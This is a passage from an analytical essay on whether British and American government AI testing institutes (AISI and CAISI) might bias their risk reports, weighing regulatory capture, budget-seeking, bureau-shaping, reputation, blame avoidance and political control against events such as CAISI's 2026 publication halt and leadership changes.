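Capture theory explains the conditions better than it explains OpenAI's request that Congress fund CAISI. A tester that can't stop a release and an end to state laws on the same risks would suit a developer well. But a company that wanted only the appearance of testing should prefer an underfunded CAISI. Under the blueprint's deadline rule, an overstretched CAISI would run out of time, and the developer could release its model untested. Khan criticizes the rule because it would bind developers least when CAISI was busiest. The funding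 OpenAI requested would therefore make the rule bind more often. Hiring more experts would also make CAISI less dependent on what developers tell it.

OpenAI's choice of tester is more suggestive. A White House order that week had put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating risks from advanced models, and OpenAI wanted CAISI to do it instead. *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (Farrell, 2026) reports that Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, gave two reasons: CAISI had sophisticated tests, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had developed a close relationship with it. The first is a good reason whatever the company's motives. Capture theory would predict the second, although any company would rather deal with testers who already know its products.

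Developers don't all want the same thing from their tester. Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed a system modeled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of models that failed. Stigler's theory can explain that too, because expensive licensing keeps out smaller rivals. OpenAI's position also changed. In September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national safety regulation, and *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists evaluations that models must pass before deployment among the company's requests. Because Stigler's theory can explain both support for licensing and opposition to it, neither is much evidence for the theory.

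OpenAI's campaign changes what a budget-seeking institute should do, whatever the company's reasons. Suppose an alarming report would add $3 million to an institute's expected budget by impressing legislators, but would cost it $5 million by losing a developer's support in the same debate. An institute that cared only about money would soften the report. The budget motive therefore predicts alarming reports only if frightening legislators would add more to the institute's budget than losing developers' support would cost it.

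### Who changed the mandates

A bureau that wants to grow should try to take on new work, so changes to its mandate can also be evidence of budget-seeking. AISI's founding is not such evidence, because the institute did not yet exist. Rishi Sunak later recalled, in a New York Times interview reprinted by The Star, that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told him at a meeting in 2023, when he was prime minister, that AI's abilities were accelerating. He created the institute later that year, so some of the alarm that led to its first budget came from developers.

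In 2025 a new British government renamed AISI and added hostile uses of AI to its work. In the United States, the Trump administration kept the institute it inherited but, as MeriTalk reports, changed its name and mission statement. The 2026 order gave an evaluation role to the National Security Agency, which took away work that CAISI would have wanted if it were trying to grow. Committee members proposed the three new tasks in Obernolte's bill.

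Politicians announced or proposed all of these changes. Staff may still have suggested some of them, because American agencies often help legislators draft amendments, and AISI was already studying cyberattacks before its name changed. The visible record better fits an institute that adapts to what politicians want than one that pushes them to expand it.

### What a larger budget would do for a tester

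AISI pays its staff, apart from senior leaders, up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. According to The Star, many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Assuming a package of $2 million, the smallest that would count as multimillion, a 10% rise in AISI's maximum salary would close about 1% of the gap. A larger budget wouldn't necessarily bring even that rise, because the pay limit applies whatever the budget.

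Some staff have given up investments as well as salary. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who co-founded AISI and now chairs it, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was heading for $900 billion by mid-2026. No plausible increase in AISI's budget could compensate him for the gain he missed.

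CAISI has the same difficulty. Kratsios told the House committee that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector, and that he hoped to recruit them for "tours of duty". People who plan to leave after two years have little to gain from campaigning for a larger budget that might arrive in the third. A tour of duty may also lead to a well-paid job at a developer, which gives the tester a financial interest besides the institute's budget.

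A larger budget can still improve the work itself. Testers would have more colleagues and could spend longer on each model. Khan expects scarce experts to be a bigger constraint than computing power for a CAISI with $100 million a year, because testing a model takes far less of it than training one. If half of CAISI's budget paid for specialists at $300,000 each, including overheads, it could employ about 17 specialists on $10 million, 33 on $20 million and 167 on $100 million. The cap on expert hires would limit this benefit, since CAISI would have to spend any leftover money on something else.

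Some of the benefits AISI's staff enjoy don't depend on its budget. For example, they have priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, which the institute could not have bought with its budget of £66 million a year. An official who wants to do ambitious research may therefore gain more from good relations with the prime minister's office than from a 10% budget increase.

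### Bureau-shaping

Patrick Dunleavy, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, developed a theory about officials of this kind. In *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991), he accepted Niskanen's premise that officials pursue their own interests but denied that this usually leads them to seek the largest budget.

Dunleavy argued that a budget increase benefits people throughout a bureau whether or not they helped to win it, so each has a reason to leave the campaigning to others. Junior officials may gain the most, through safer jobs and better chances of promotion, but they have little influence. The senior officials who do have influence already hold the best jobs and would have to do most of the arguing. Dunleavy also distinguished a bureau's core budget, which pays for its own staff and running costs, from money that it passes on to others. Senior officials gain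 little from the money passed on.

In Dunleavy's bureau-shaping theory, senior officials gain more by reshaping their bureau than by enlarging its budget. He expected them to prefer a small, elite unit with interesting work, close to the center of power, and to hand routine tasks to contractors or other agencies.

AISI looks a lot like such a unit. It describes itself as a "startup in the government" and advertises its backing from the prime minister's office, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because ministers may have wanted a small elite unit for their own reasons, and AISI would naturally describe its work as exciting on a website meant to attract researchers.

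Bureau-shaping predicts that staff will prefer novel tests to dull ones, but not whether they will lean towards alarm or reassurance in general. They would rather find out whether a model can escape human control than repeat a check of whether it gives different loan advice to men and women. If a report stated clearly what the institute had tested, this preference would produce no gap between *R* and *E*, but the public would know more about unusual dangers than about common ones.

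The theory also predicts that leaders will be glad to give routine work away. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI certify private companies to carry out regular assessments and keep the tests of the most advanced models for itself. A budget-maximizing director should want all of that work and the money for it, while a bureau-shaping director should be content with the division. The bureau-shaping director should also be reluctant to see the institute become a regulator with inspectors, appeals and lawsuits.

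Dunleavy's point about collective action is less convincing for a small institute. One official's efforts are unlikely to change the budget of a ministry of 20,000 people, but a director can probably change the budget of an institute of 20. If the director of CAISI doesn't campaign for money, it is more likely because the job has other attractions than because someone else might do it.

### Reputation for expertise

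Daniel Carpenter, who helped write the strict definition of capture, thinks agencies care most about their reputations. His history of the US Food and Drug Administration, *Reputation and Power* (2010), treats an agency's reputation as a set of beliefs that several audiences hold about its distinctive abilities and duties. These audiences may judge its technical skill, its results, its fairness in following procedures, or its moral commitment to protecting people. An agency with a strong reputation gets more freedom from politicians and more deference from companies.

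Reputation matters even more to an institute because it has no legal powers. Its staff therefore have reason to avoid mistakes that outsiders can expose, whether they overstate or understate risk. This should keep reports on open-weight models close to the evidence, since outsiders can test those models themselves. Mistakes about an unreleased model are harder to expose, although the developer can contradict an exaggeration at once and the public can test the model after its release.

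Wanting to protect a reputation for scientific care can also lead staff to understate a danger. If the evidence suggests a serious danger but doesn't prove it, the safest report for them may be one with so many caveats that readers miss the danger. *R* would then be below *E* even though nobody had tried to please a developer.

But an institute needs more than care to become well known. Speed and striking results attract attention. Security experts widely cited AISI's quick report on Mythos, whereas a report that a new model resembles the last one will attract little notice. Scientists most value a report that survives checking, but a busy minister may prefer one that contains news. Concern for reputation will therefore restrain alarm most when the audience staff care about can check their work.

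### Blame for the wrong mistake

The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians often care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit, because voters notice their losses more than their gains. Similarly, officials who test for danger may get little credit for a correct assessment and a lot of blame for a wrong one.

Let *q* be the probability, given the evidence, that a danger is real. Let *M* be the blame staff expect if they say nothing and the danger turns out to be real, and *F* the blame for a warning that proves false. Staff who want only to avoid blame will issue a warning if

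*q* × *M* > (1 − *q*) × *F*

which is the same as

*q* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the harm to staff is 90 from a missed danger (*M*) and 10 from a false alarm (*F*). They will then warn whenever the danger is more than 10% likely. If the harm to the public is 60 from a missed danger and 40 from a false alarm, a warning is worthwhile for the public only when the danger is more than 40% likely. Between 10% and 40%, staff protect themselves by warning even though the public would be better off if they didn't.

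Warning too readily isn't necessarily alarm bias. If the report gives the probability as 15%, a sensible reader learns what the evidence supports and *R* equals *E*. The bias appears when the authors leave out the figure and write that the model "could enable" an attack. That wording protects them if an attack happens and isn't clearly false if none does.

An institute's lack of legal powers should make *F* smaller. A drug regulator that wrongly rejects a medicine must face the patients who wanted it and the company that made it. An institute can't keep a model off the market, so whoever acted on its advice gets the blame for any delay. A false alarm is also hard to expose if the developer responds by adding safeguards, because nobody can tell whether the attack would have happened without them.

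Other people can make *F* larger, though. A developer may withdraw access after a warning, and a government that wants rapid AI development may punish officials who seem to obstruct it. If *F* is 90 and *M* is 10, staff will warn only when they are more than 90% sure. Blame avoidance therefore biases staff toward reassurance when those who dislike warnings have more power than those who would suffer from a missed danger.

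Staff can also avoid both kinds of public error by publishing nothing, but this protects them only while nobody notices. By August 2026, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its test results.

### Commitment to the mission

Niskanen conceded that some officials are zealots who care more about their bureau's purpose than their own comfort. He thought this made little difference to his prediction, since zealots also need money to achieve anything. But they want money for a particular purpose and should turn down growth that would distract them from it. They should also resist pressure to soften a finding, and may resign if they are overruled.

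The pay gap makes people who see more danger from AI more likely than others to join an institute. Suppose ten equally skilled experts each give the danger a different rating from 1 to 10, and those who see more danger would give up more income to reduce it. If AISI's salary attracts only those at 7 or above, its staff will have an average rating of 8.5, compared with 5.5 for the whole group. This can happen even if nobody favors worried applicants. If better pay also attracted everyone from 3 upward, the average would fall to 6.5. A larger budget could therefore reduce alarm bias if the institute spent it on salaries, which is the opposite of what the budget-maximizing model suggests.

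Real applicants also come for prestige, interesting problems or later job offers, so the effect is probably weaker than in this example. The experts at 8 or 9 may also be right. Selection explains why an institute's staff might be more worried than other experts, but it isn't evidence about which group has judged the danger correctly.

Critics have made a more specific claim since 2023: that the institutes took their staff and ideas from a movement worried about catastrophic AI risk. They usually mean effective altruism, whose followers try to work out where money and effort do the most good, and many of whom give AI a high priority. There is evidence for the connection:

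- Hogarth warned of "God-like AI" in a *Financial Times* essay in April 2023, two months before the British government appointed him to lead the taskforce that became AISI.
- Leung had worked on AI governance at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a center known for its research on threats to human survival.
- Yoshua Bengio, a member of AISI's advisory board, signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.
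- Paul Christiano, whom the US institute appointed as its head of AI safety in 2024, had publicly put the chance of an AI takeover at 10–20%. VentureBeat reported that some staff at the parent agency objected to his expected appointment because of his links to effective altruism.

None of this shows that the institutes' results are wrong, and a worried tester can't make a model produce a working attack that is beyond its abilities. In 2023 few people outside this community and the developers had tested models for catastrophic abilities, so a government that wanted experienced testers had few other places to recruit. AISI also recruited widely. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was the chief AI officer of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, and its staff include former intelligence officials and academics.

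Testers can decide what to look for and how long to keep trying, and commitment to a mission should affect these choices most. Someone who expects disaster may run another thousand attempts after a model refuses, when a skeptic would stop. The extra attempts improve the evidence if the report describes the effort accurately. But staff who already believe the danger is grave may also sincerely interpret an ambiguous result as confirmation.

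The same connections could bring the institutes closer to the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic employ many people with similar worries, and their leaders helped persuade Sunak that AI needed attention. A shared concern about catastrophe can therefore be a form of cultural capture. Khan observes that OpenAI's blueprint defines safety almost entirely as preventing catastrophes and leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs. Khan considers this defensible, because catastrophes are the worst harms, but also convenient, because regulating everyday harms imposes continuing costs on a company that sells products. An institute could share this emphasis out of conviction and still benefit the developers.

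### A few dozen specialists or a few hundred

At CAISI's size, the strongest motives are probably commitment to the mission and concern for reputation. When a dozen or two people do all the testing, colleagues elsewhere can often tell who was responsible for a result, and their opinion will still matter to the tester after leaving. Low pay attracts people who believe in the work, and short stays give them little interest in next year's budget. But the institute still needs enough money to survive, so a threat to close it could make even its most idealistic staff consider pleasing its funders.

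Bureau-shaping fits AISI's leaders better than CAISI's. AISI has the prestige, computing power and access to the prime minister that make a small elite unit attractive to run, while CAISI had trouble keeping a director in 2026. Blame avoidance could bias either institute, but the direction of the bias depends on whether staff fear a missed attack or an angry minister more.

The desire for a larger budget should become stronger as an institute grows. An institute with several hundred specialists needs managers whose rank depends on the size of their teams, and permanent staff who will still be there when a budget increase arrives. Niskanen had such officials in mind. The $100 million that Obernolte thinks CAISI needs could let it raise salaries and so hire people who are less worried about AI, but it would also create more jobs that depend on Congress's continued concern about AI.

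## Control by ministers and presidents

Politicians set an institute's budget, choose its director and decide whether it may publish. Staff who adapt their findings to what these politicians want could produce biased reports even if they didn't care about developers or a bigger budget. Political control is therefore a third explanation for bias, but it doesn't predict the direction, because a minister may want to hear that AI is dangerous or that it is safe.

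Let *P* be the level of risk that an institute's political masters would like its reports to convey, and *w* the weight that staff give to this wish, a number between 0 and 1. Then

*R* = (1 − *w*) × *E* + *w* × *P*

and the bias, *R* − *E*, equals *w* × (*P* − *E*). With invented values of 6 for *E*, 2 for *P* and 0.5 for *w*, the reports convey a risk of 4, which is reassurance bias. If an election brings in a minister who would prefer a 10, the same evidence produces an 8, which is alarm bias. Political control should therefore show up as a change in reports that follows a change of masters, without any change in the models.

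### The Federal Trade Commission and the coal mines

The best-known evidence concerns the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. In the 1970s it sued the largest oil producers and cereal makers and tried to curb advertising aimed at children. By 1979 it had a reputation for escaping congressional control. Senators attacked it at hearings, and Congress halted its most controversial investigations over the next two years. Weingast and Moran tested whether the FTC deserved this reputation in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983), using a model that adds a legislature to Stigler and Peltzman's theory of regulation.

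Earlier writers had inferred that such agencies were independent from the fact that Congress seldom held hearings about them and barely examined their budgets and appointments. Weingast and Moran, in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, reply that Congress would look just as inactive if its control worked perfectly. Committees can reward agencies through their budgets, influence who gets appointed, and use hearings to punish agencies that defy them. An agency that expects to be punished for defiance will comply, so outsiders won't see any punishment.

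To test whether the FTC was independent or under congressional control, Weingast and Moran used the scores that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal campaign group, gives to legislators. The scores alone predicted 82% of senators' votes on FTC issues. Weingast and Moran then compared the scores of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw the FTC with the kinds of cases the FTC brought from 1964 to 1976. When the subcommittee favored consumer activism, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a newer consumer law, and a smaller share under older laws on textile labels and small business.

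The clash of 1979 came after a sudden change in the subcommittee's membership. Only two of its six members in 1977 had served on it in 1976. Between 1977 and 1979 its average score fell from 57 to 26, while the average for the whole Senate fell only from 46 to 38. The FTC had many cases under way and couldn't change direction as fast. On this account, the FTC had been following its overseers, and the new senators were reversing their predecessors' policy.

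The result is famous but open to doubt. Critics disputed it, and Weingast and Moran replied in *Congress and Regulatory Agency Choice* (1986). According to anonymous study notes on Wikisum, titled *Weingast and Moran*, the original statistics had serious problems and the pair redid them with a co-author in 1986. Even if the correlation is sound, it could have arisen because senators and FTC officials were responding to the same public mood.

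Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer separate political control from industry influence more directly in *Conditional Forbearance as an Alternative to Capture* (2014), a study of coal mines. They describe a regulatory agency as a chain of superiors and subordinates, in which officials at each level respond to incentives set by the level above. If the people at the top change, or change their minds, the conduct of those below should change too. Gordon and Hafer examined how the US Mine Safety and Health Administration responded to mining accidents. According to Moss and Carpenter's summary, political appointees measurably affected enforcement over and above the industry's influence, and public attention to mine safety also mattered. An agency may therefore be lenient because its political leaders want it to be, even if the industry has not captured its inspectors.

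Politicians should find it easier to control an AI institute than the FTC. AISI and CAISI are both part of government departments, so a minister or secretary can give them instructions without holding a hearing or changing a law.

### Two institutes lose the word "safety"

On February 14, 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) and added hostile uses of AI to its work. AISI also became a partner of the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, welcomed the prospect of research into the security risks of military AI, but warned that superficial checks in the name of security could give these systems a "clean chit" before they were ready. She wanted evaluations insulated from industry partnerships.

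Capture theory would predict what Khlaaf warned about, a security label that makes weak scrutiny look strong. The change of mandate could also suit developers because research on hostile users puts some of the blame for harm on people outside the company. A budget-seeking institute would have wanted the change too, because governments spend heavily on security, though AISI's budget rose only slightly that year. Political control explains the timing best, because a new government with its own priorities had taken office the previous summer and could rename the institute without anyone else's approval.

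The American change followed on June 3, 2025, less than five months after Donald Trump returned to office. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. CAISI would be industry's main point of contact in the government and would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also look for hidden backdoors in foreign models and represent the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

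Observers disagreed about how much had changed. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (MacKenzie) quotes a statement describing the new body as a continuation of the institute's core mission. Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risks and public accountability toward innovation, speed and competition with other countries. The task list supports both readings, because the voluntary tests continued but the institute also acquired the diplomatic job of arguing against foreign regulation. That job conflicts with testing because it gives staff a reason to avoid publishing findings that a foreign regulator could quote.

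The list strongly favors developers, so capture theory can explain it. But it came from the commerce secretary, which puts any capture above the institute. The budget-maximizing model predicts that extra money comes with extra tasks, but CAISI's allocation didn't rise. A new administration gave its own aims to a body it had inherited, as political control again predicts. A Labour government in London and a Republican one in Washington dropped the same word within four months, so party ideology alone can't be the reason. Both governments may have wanted the economic growth that AI companies promised, or the companies may have persuaded them both.

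### A director removed after four days

In April 2026 CAISI hired Collin Burns, who had been a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, as its director. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes a Washington Post account based on anonymous sources. It reports that Burns started on a Monday and the White House forced him out that Thursday. Officials were worried about his past at Anthropic, and some senior figures had not known beforehand that he had been chosen. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job.

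*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a milder version from the Commerce Department, which thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said it had decided to move in a different direction. By this account, he was still in the hiring process when the department picked Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

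Anthropic was then in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon, which had labeled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. Even so, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met officials at the White House on April 17, the Friday before Burns started, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). The White House called the meeting "productive and constructive" and wanted wider access to Mythos. Apparently it was willing to use Anthropic's model even though it would not let a former Anthropic researcher run the tests.

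If Anthropic had captured CAISI, Burns should have kept his job. Capture by one of Anthropic's competitors could explain his removal, but none of the accounts mentions a competitor. Budget-seeking staff would have wanted a director who knew the technology and could get on with the White House, so the budget-seeking model makes no clear prediction. The theory of political control predicts that politicians will reject appointees they distrust, and appointments are one of the means of control that Weingast and Moran describe.

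The episode could also affect staff who kept their jobs, even without any instruction from the White House. A tester who sees a director lose his post over a link to Anthropic may hesitate to write anything that looks favorable to the company, even if the evidence supports it. But Burns lost the job because of where he had worked, and nobody has reported that his superiors objected to a test result, so the idea that his removal changed any findings is a guess.

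### The order to stop publishing

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced models for their hacking abilities. According to Senator Budd's office (2026), the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would develop secret tests, and the NSA's director would decide when to share results with developers and researchers. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) adds that CAISI's parent agency would help set up the process, and that the NSA would then determine which models were advanced enough for it to cover.

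A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes that report. The instruction came amid concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. CAISI could still test models and share results inside the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

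The budget-maximizing model does not easily explain an institute's silence. Published reports are the best way for an institute to promote its work, so one that wanted to grow would keep producing them and fight to keep its work. CAISI may have wanted to do this but had no choice, so the episode shows how little power its staff had and little about their motives. An institute that wants a larger budget can also gain from briefing its funders in secret, but under the June order the NSA was better placed than CAISI to do so.

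Capture theory explains the halt in publication slightly better, because developers avoid embarrassment if nobody publishes their models' weaknesses, and the public has to rely more on what the companies say about themselves. But OpenAI had just proposed requiring developers to publish CAISI's findings. CAISI had also recently published unfavorable reports on Chinese models, which benefited American developers until the reports stopped.

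The theory of political control predicts that officials will close an outlet they don't control, as they did here. The innocent explanation is that published details could help attackers. That would justify withholding some details or delaying a report, but it is a weaker reason to end all publication, including short summaries of how safe a model is.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House on June 26 to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He supported the NSA's role but argued that open findings help researchers and let businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. The day before, a House committee had approved the bill to make CAISI permanent. Weingast and Moran's theory predicts that an agency will follow the legislators who oversee it. CAISI instead followed the White House, and five months later it still wasn't publishing. Congress can take months to pass the laws and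 budgets it uses to control an institute, while a White House official can stop it from publishing with one instruction.

### Rival testers inside the American government

The June order followed a struggle among officials over who should handle AI. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes a clash between Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, and Bessent's allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, regained influence when he imposed export controls on Anthropic's models that month. Fall and Cairncross were both holding technical meetings in Washington.

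Accounts differ on who won. The Wall Street Journal called the order a victory for both Bessent and Cairncross. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* points out that the order put the Treasury in charge of a new clearinghouse for AI-related security flaws and gave Cairncross's office only a consulting role, although much of the government's expertise was in that office and in the Defense and Homeland Security departments.

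The budget-maximizing model may fit this contest better than it fits CAISI. A department that takes over AI testing gains work, staff and a claim on future budgets. But Bessent was also responding to a real concern about banks' computers, so his part in the contest doesn't prove that he wanted a bigger department. Niskanen's case for rivalry between bureaus depends on a sponsor that compares them. Here, the officials who chose between the testers were competing for the work themselves, and nobody seems to have compared the quality of the tests.

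This reduced outside checks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, and that nobody is in a position to catch its errors. It proposes using federally funded research centers as independent assessors. These centers work under government contracts that restrict other work, so they don't need developers' money. This would protect them from capture by developers but not from political control, since their contracts come from the Defense Department and other agencies.

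Moving the tests to the NSA still leaves them exposed to politics. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the NSA's leadership was purged for political reasons in 2025, and CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials.

### A vacancy, another name and a closer White House

Fall resigned in July 2026, three months after his appointment. Axios' *Scoop* reports that Arvind Raman, the new head of CAISI's parent agency, became acting director, and that the Commerce Department expected to name a successor within weeks. The department had not named one by November. A Commerce official said that Fall's appointment had always been temporary, though the department's April announcement had called him simply the next director.

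No public account links Fall's resignation to a finding or an instruction, so it is weak evidence for any of the theories. The long vacancy is a little more informative. Developers and a budget-seeking staff would normally want a director with influence, but CAISI went without one. Politicians who want to control an institute may find an acting head convenient, but they may also just struggle to fill a job that two people have lost in one year.

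The autumn name change probably had nothing to do with CAISI's work. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) explains that an executive order had required the whole executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". None of the three theories would have predicted the change, except in implying that a president has the power to rename things.

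The change in whom CAISI reports to matters more. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press in a story carried by ABC News that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Critics fear that the arrangement could lead to findings being altered or muted in deference to the technology industry. Others argue that closeness to the president could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

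Both could happen. In the formula above, a closer relationship raises *w*, and a grateful president might also raise the budget. A budget-seeking director would accept the arrangement, while one who cared mainly about a reputation for expertise would hesitate. Whether the findings then become more reassuring depends on *P*. The critics assume that the White House wants low numbers, and its generally hands-off policy supports that assumption. But in June the same administration treated Anthropic's models as dangerous enough to restrict. A White House that favors some developers could want reassuring findings about their models and alarming findings about their competitors' models.

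CAISI publishes nothing, so outsiders can't tell whether it advises the president honestly or just obeys him. The arrangement would look better if CAISI published a finding that embarrassed the administration or a company close to it.

### Influencing the masters instead

If politicians control an institute, developers have less reason to try to influence its staff. A developer that persuades testers to soften one report has to start again with the next model, whereas persuading a minister that the risks are small lowers *P* and changes every later report. When *w* is 0.5, reducing *P* by 4 reduces *R* by 2. The testers may never learn that a company was involved. Weingast and Moran could present their theory as an extension of Stigler's because the pressure that reaches an agency through politicians may still start with an industry.

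There are signs of this in how the June order was made. In May, CyberScoop reported, Trump postponed an earlier version hours before he was due to sign it. That draft would have given agencies 90 days to test new models. The Brennan Center cites media reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as the White House's AI adviser in March, was instrumental in the delay. Sacks dropped his opposition once the testing period was cut to 30 days. The Brennan Center adds that some developers had made large donations to Trump or his projects while lobbying for exemptions from regulation, and that they can appeal to him directly.

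Sacks also moved to the president's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to Axios. Trump has since asked the council for a report on AI's risks. While CAISI's own findings stay private, the public may learn about those risks from a council that includes Sacks, an opponent of longer testing.

A company can also use politicians against another company. Amazon took concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Bessent. The export controls followed, and the Brennan Center says Commerce apparently acted because another company had tipped it off about a loophole. Amazon sells its own models, but it is also a large investor in Anthropic and may have found a real flaw. Either way, Amazon complained to a cabinet member, although the government had a center whose job was to test such models.

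None of this proves that the industry controls the administration's view of AI. Trump said that the longer review would stifle innovation, and he may have thought so before Sacks called. Politicians also favor industries because their voters do. Christopher Carrigan found this in his study of the Minerals Management Service, which many people considered captured by the oil companies it oversaw. As Moss and Carpenter report, some of the pressure to help the industry came from voters and elected legislators, who had given the agency aims that could conflict.

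Successive drafts of the same report would be the most useful evidence. If developers had captured the testers, the first draft would already understate the test results. If the pressure came through politicians, the testers' draft would match the results, and the text would become milder as it passed through the department and the White House. Records of meetings could then show whether a company had spoken to the official who made the change and whether the new wording resembled what the company had asked for.

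Investigators could also compare how reports on different developers were changed. A president who sincerely thinks AI is safe should want mild reports about every developer's models. If the changes mainly helped the administration's donors and friends, while reports on a company it disliked stayed the same or became harsher, sincere belief would not explain the pattern well. Congress could ask for the drafts and meeting records, but an outside researcher would have to wait for a leak or a lawsuit.

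## Telling the theories apart, and telling bias from accuracy

An alarming report from an institute supports neither the budget-seeking theory nor the capture theory until someone has worked out how alarming an accurate report would have been. The institute may be seeking a larger budget or favoring companies that gain when a competitor looks dangerous, but it may also be describing a real danger accurately.

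An alarming report is only weak evidence of bias unless other tests have shown that the model is fairly harmless. Some invented probabilities illustrate this. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 25% chance that an institute exaggerates to raise money, and that such an institute would always raise the alarm. If the model is dangerous, an honest institute might raise the alarm nine times in ten, so an alarming report increases the reader's suspicion only from 25% to 27%. If other tests have already shown that the model is fairly harmless, an honest institute might raise the alarm one time in ten, and the same report increases the suspicion to 77%.

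Another problem is that a flexible theory can fit opposite findings. Capture fits a mild report, as a favor to the developer, and a harsh one, as a favor to its competitors. Budget-seeking fits a harsh report meant to bring in money and a mild one meant to show that the institute's work is succeeding. If a theory makes harsh and mild reports equally likely, seeing one of them is no evidence for it. Political control is the most flexible theory, because a minister may want either. It can explain a report only if separate evidence, such as earlier speeches, shows what the minister wanted before the report came out.

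Identifying who benefits from a report doesn't show whether it is biased. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, cite the economist Roger Noll's warning that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is almost certain to find some. Similarly, almost any report on an AI model will help one of its developer's competitors.

### Predictions that conflict

Telling the theories apart requires an observation on which they disagree. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) finds one for the US state commissioners who regulate electricity prices. When a company's costs fall, the commissioners can open a review and cut its prices, but they may leave it alone. Capture predicts this leniency, and so does fear of criticism, because a company that loses a review will publicize any mistake, while a company left alone will keep quiet.

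Capture and fear of criticism predict different effects from longer terms of office. In Leaver's version of capture, regulators with longer terms are cheaper for companies to bribe, so longer terms should mean fewer reviews when costs are falling. If commissioners are afraid of criticism, longer terms should mean more reviews, because commissioners can worry less about impressing their next employer. The data contradicted the capture prediction. Moving from a five-year to a six-year term was associated with a 12-point rise in the probability of a review where operating expenses were lowest, and with no change where they were highest.

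This doesn't rule out every kind of capture. The Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* points out that commissioners with short terms may open fewer reviews because they are still learning the job. It adds that Leaver tested a narrow version of capture, close to bribery. It also notes that the companies best able to embarrass a regulator are often also best able to reward one.

The table applies the same method to AI institutes, treating each explanation as if it operated alone. "Partners" are developers that give the institute early access, and "rivals" are competing developers that don't.

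| Observation | Capture | Budget-seeking | Political control | Plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner and rival models | Reports understate partners' risks and overstate rivals' | Reports overstate both | Reports favor whichever developers the government favors | Reports match the evidence for both |
| Timing around budget decisions | No particular pattern | More alarm before a decision | No pattern, unless the government wants one | Reports follow test results, whatever the budget calendar |
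| Change of government | Little change while the partners stay the same | Alarm continues, but about threats the new government will pay to reduce | Reports move toward the new government's view | No change unless the evidence changes |
| Independent testers | They find more risk in partners' models and less in rivals' | They find less risk in both | They disagree with the institute in the direction the government prefers | They agree, apart from random error |
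| Later events | Partners' models cause more harm than the reports implied, and rivals' less | Both cause less harm than the reports implied | The errors run in the direction the government preferred | Harm occurs about as often as the reports implied |

The two theories conflict most clearly over partners' models, where capture predicts reassuring reports and budget-seeking predicts alarming ones. Both predict exaggerated reports about rivals, so no number of such reports would help to choose between them.

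If partners get milder reports, the reason may still be innocent. Carpenter notes in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013) that officials' decisions may match an industry's wishes because the public interest coincides with the industry's. His *Protection without Capture* (2004) shows that an honest regulator can favor familiar companies, even those with below-average reputations for safety. An institute could also find more faults in an unfamiliar developer's model because it tests the model for longer.

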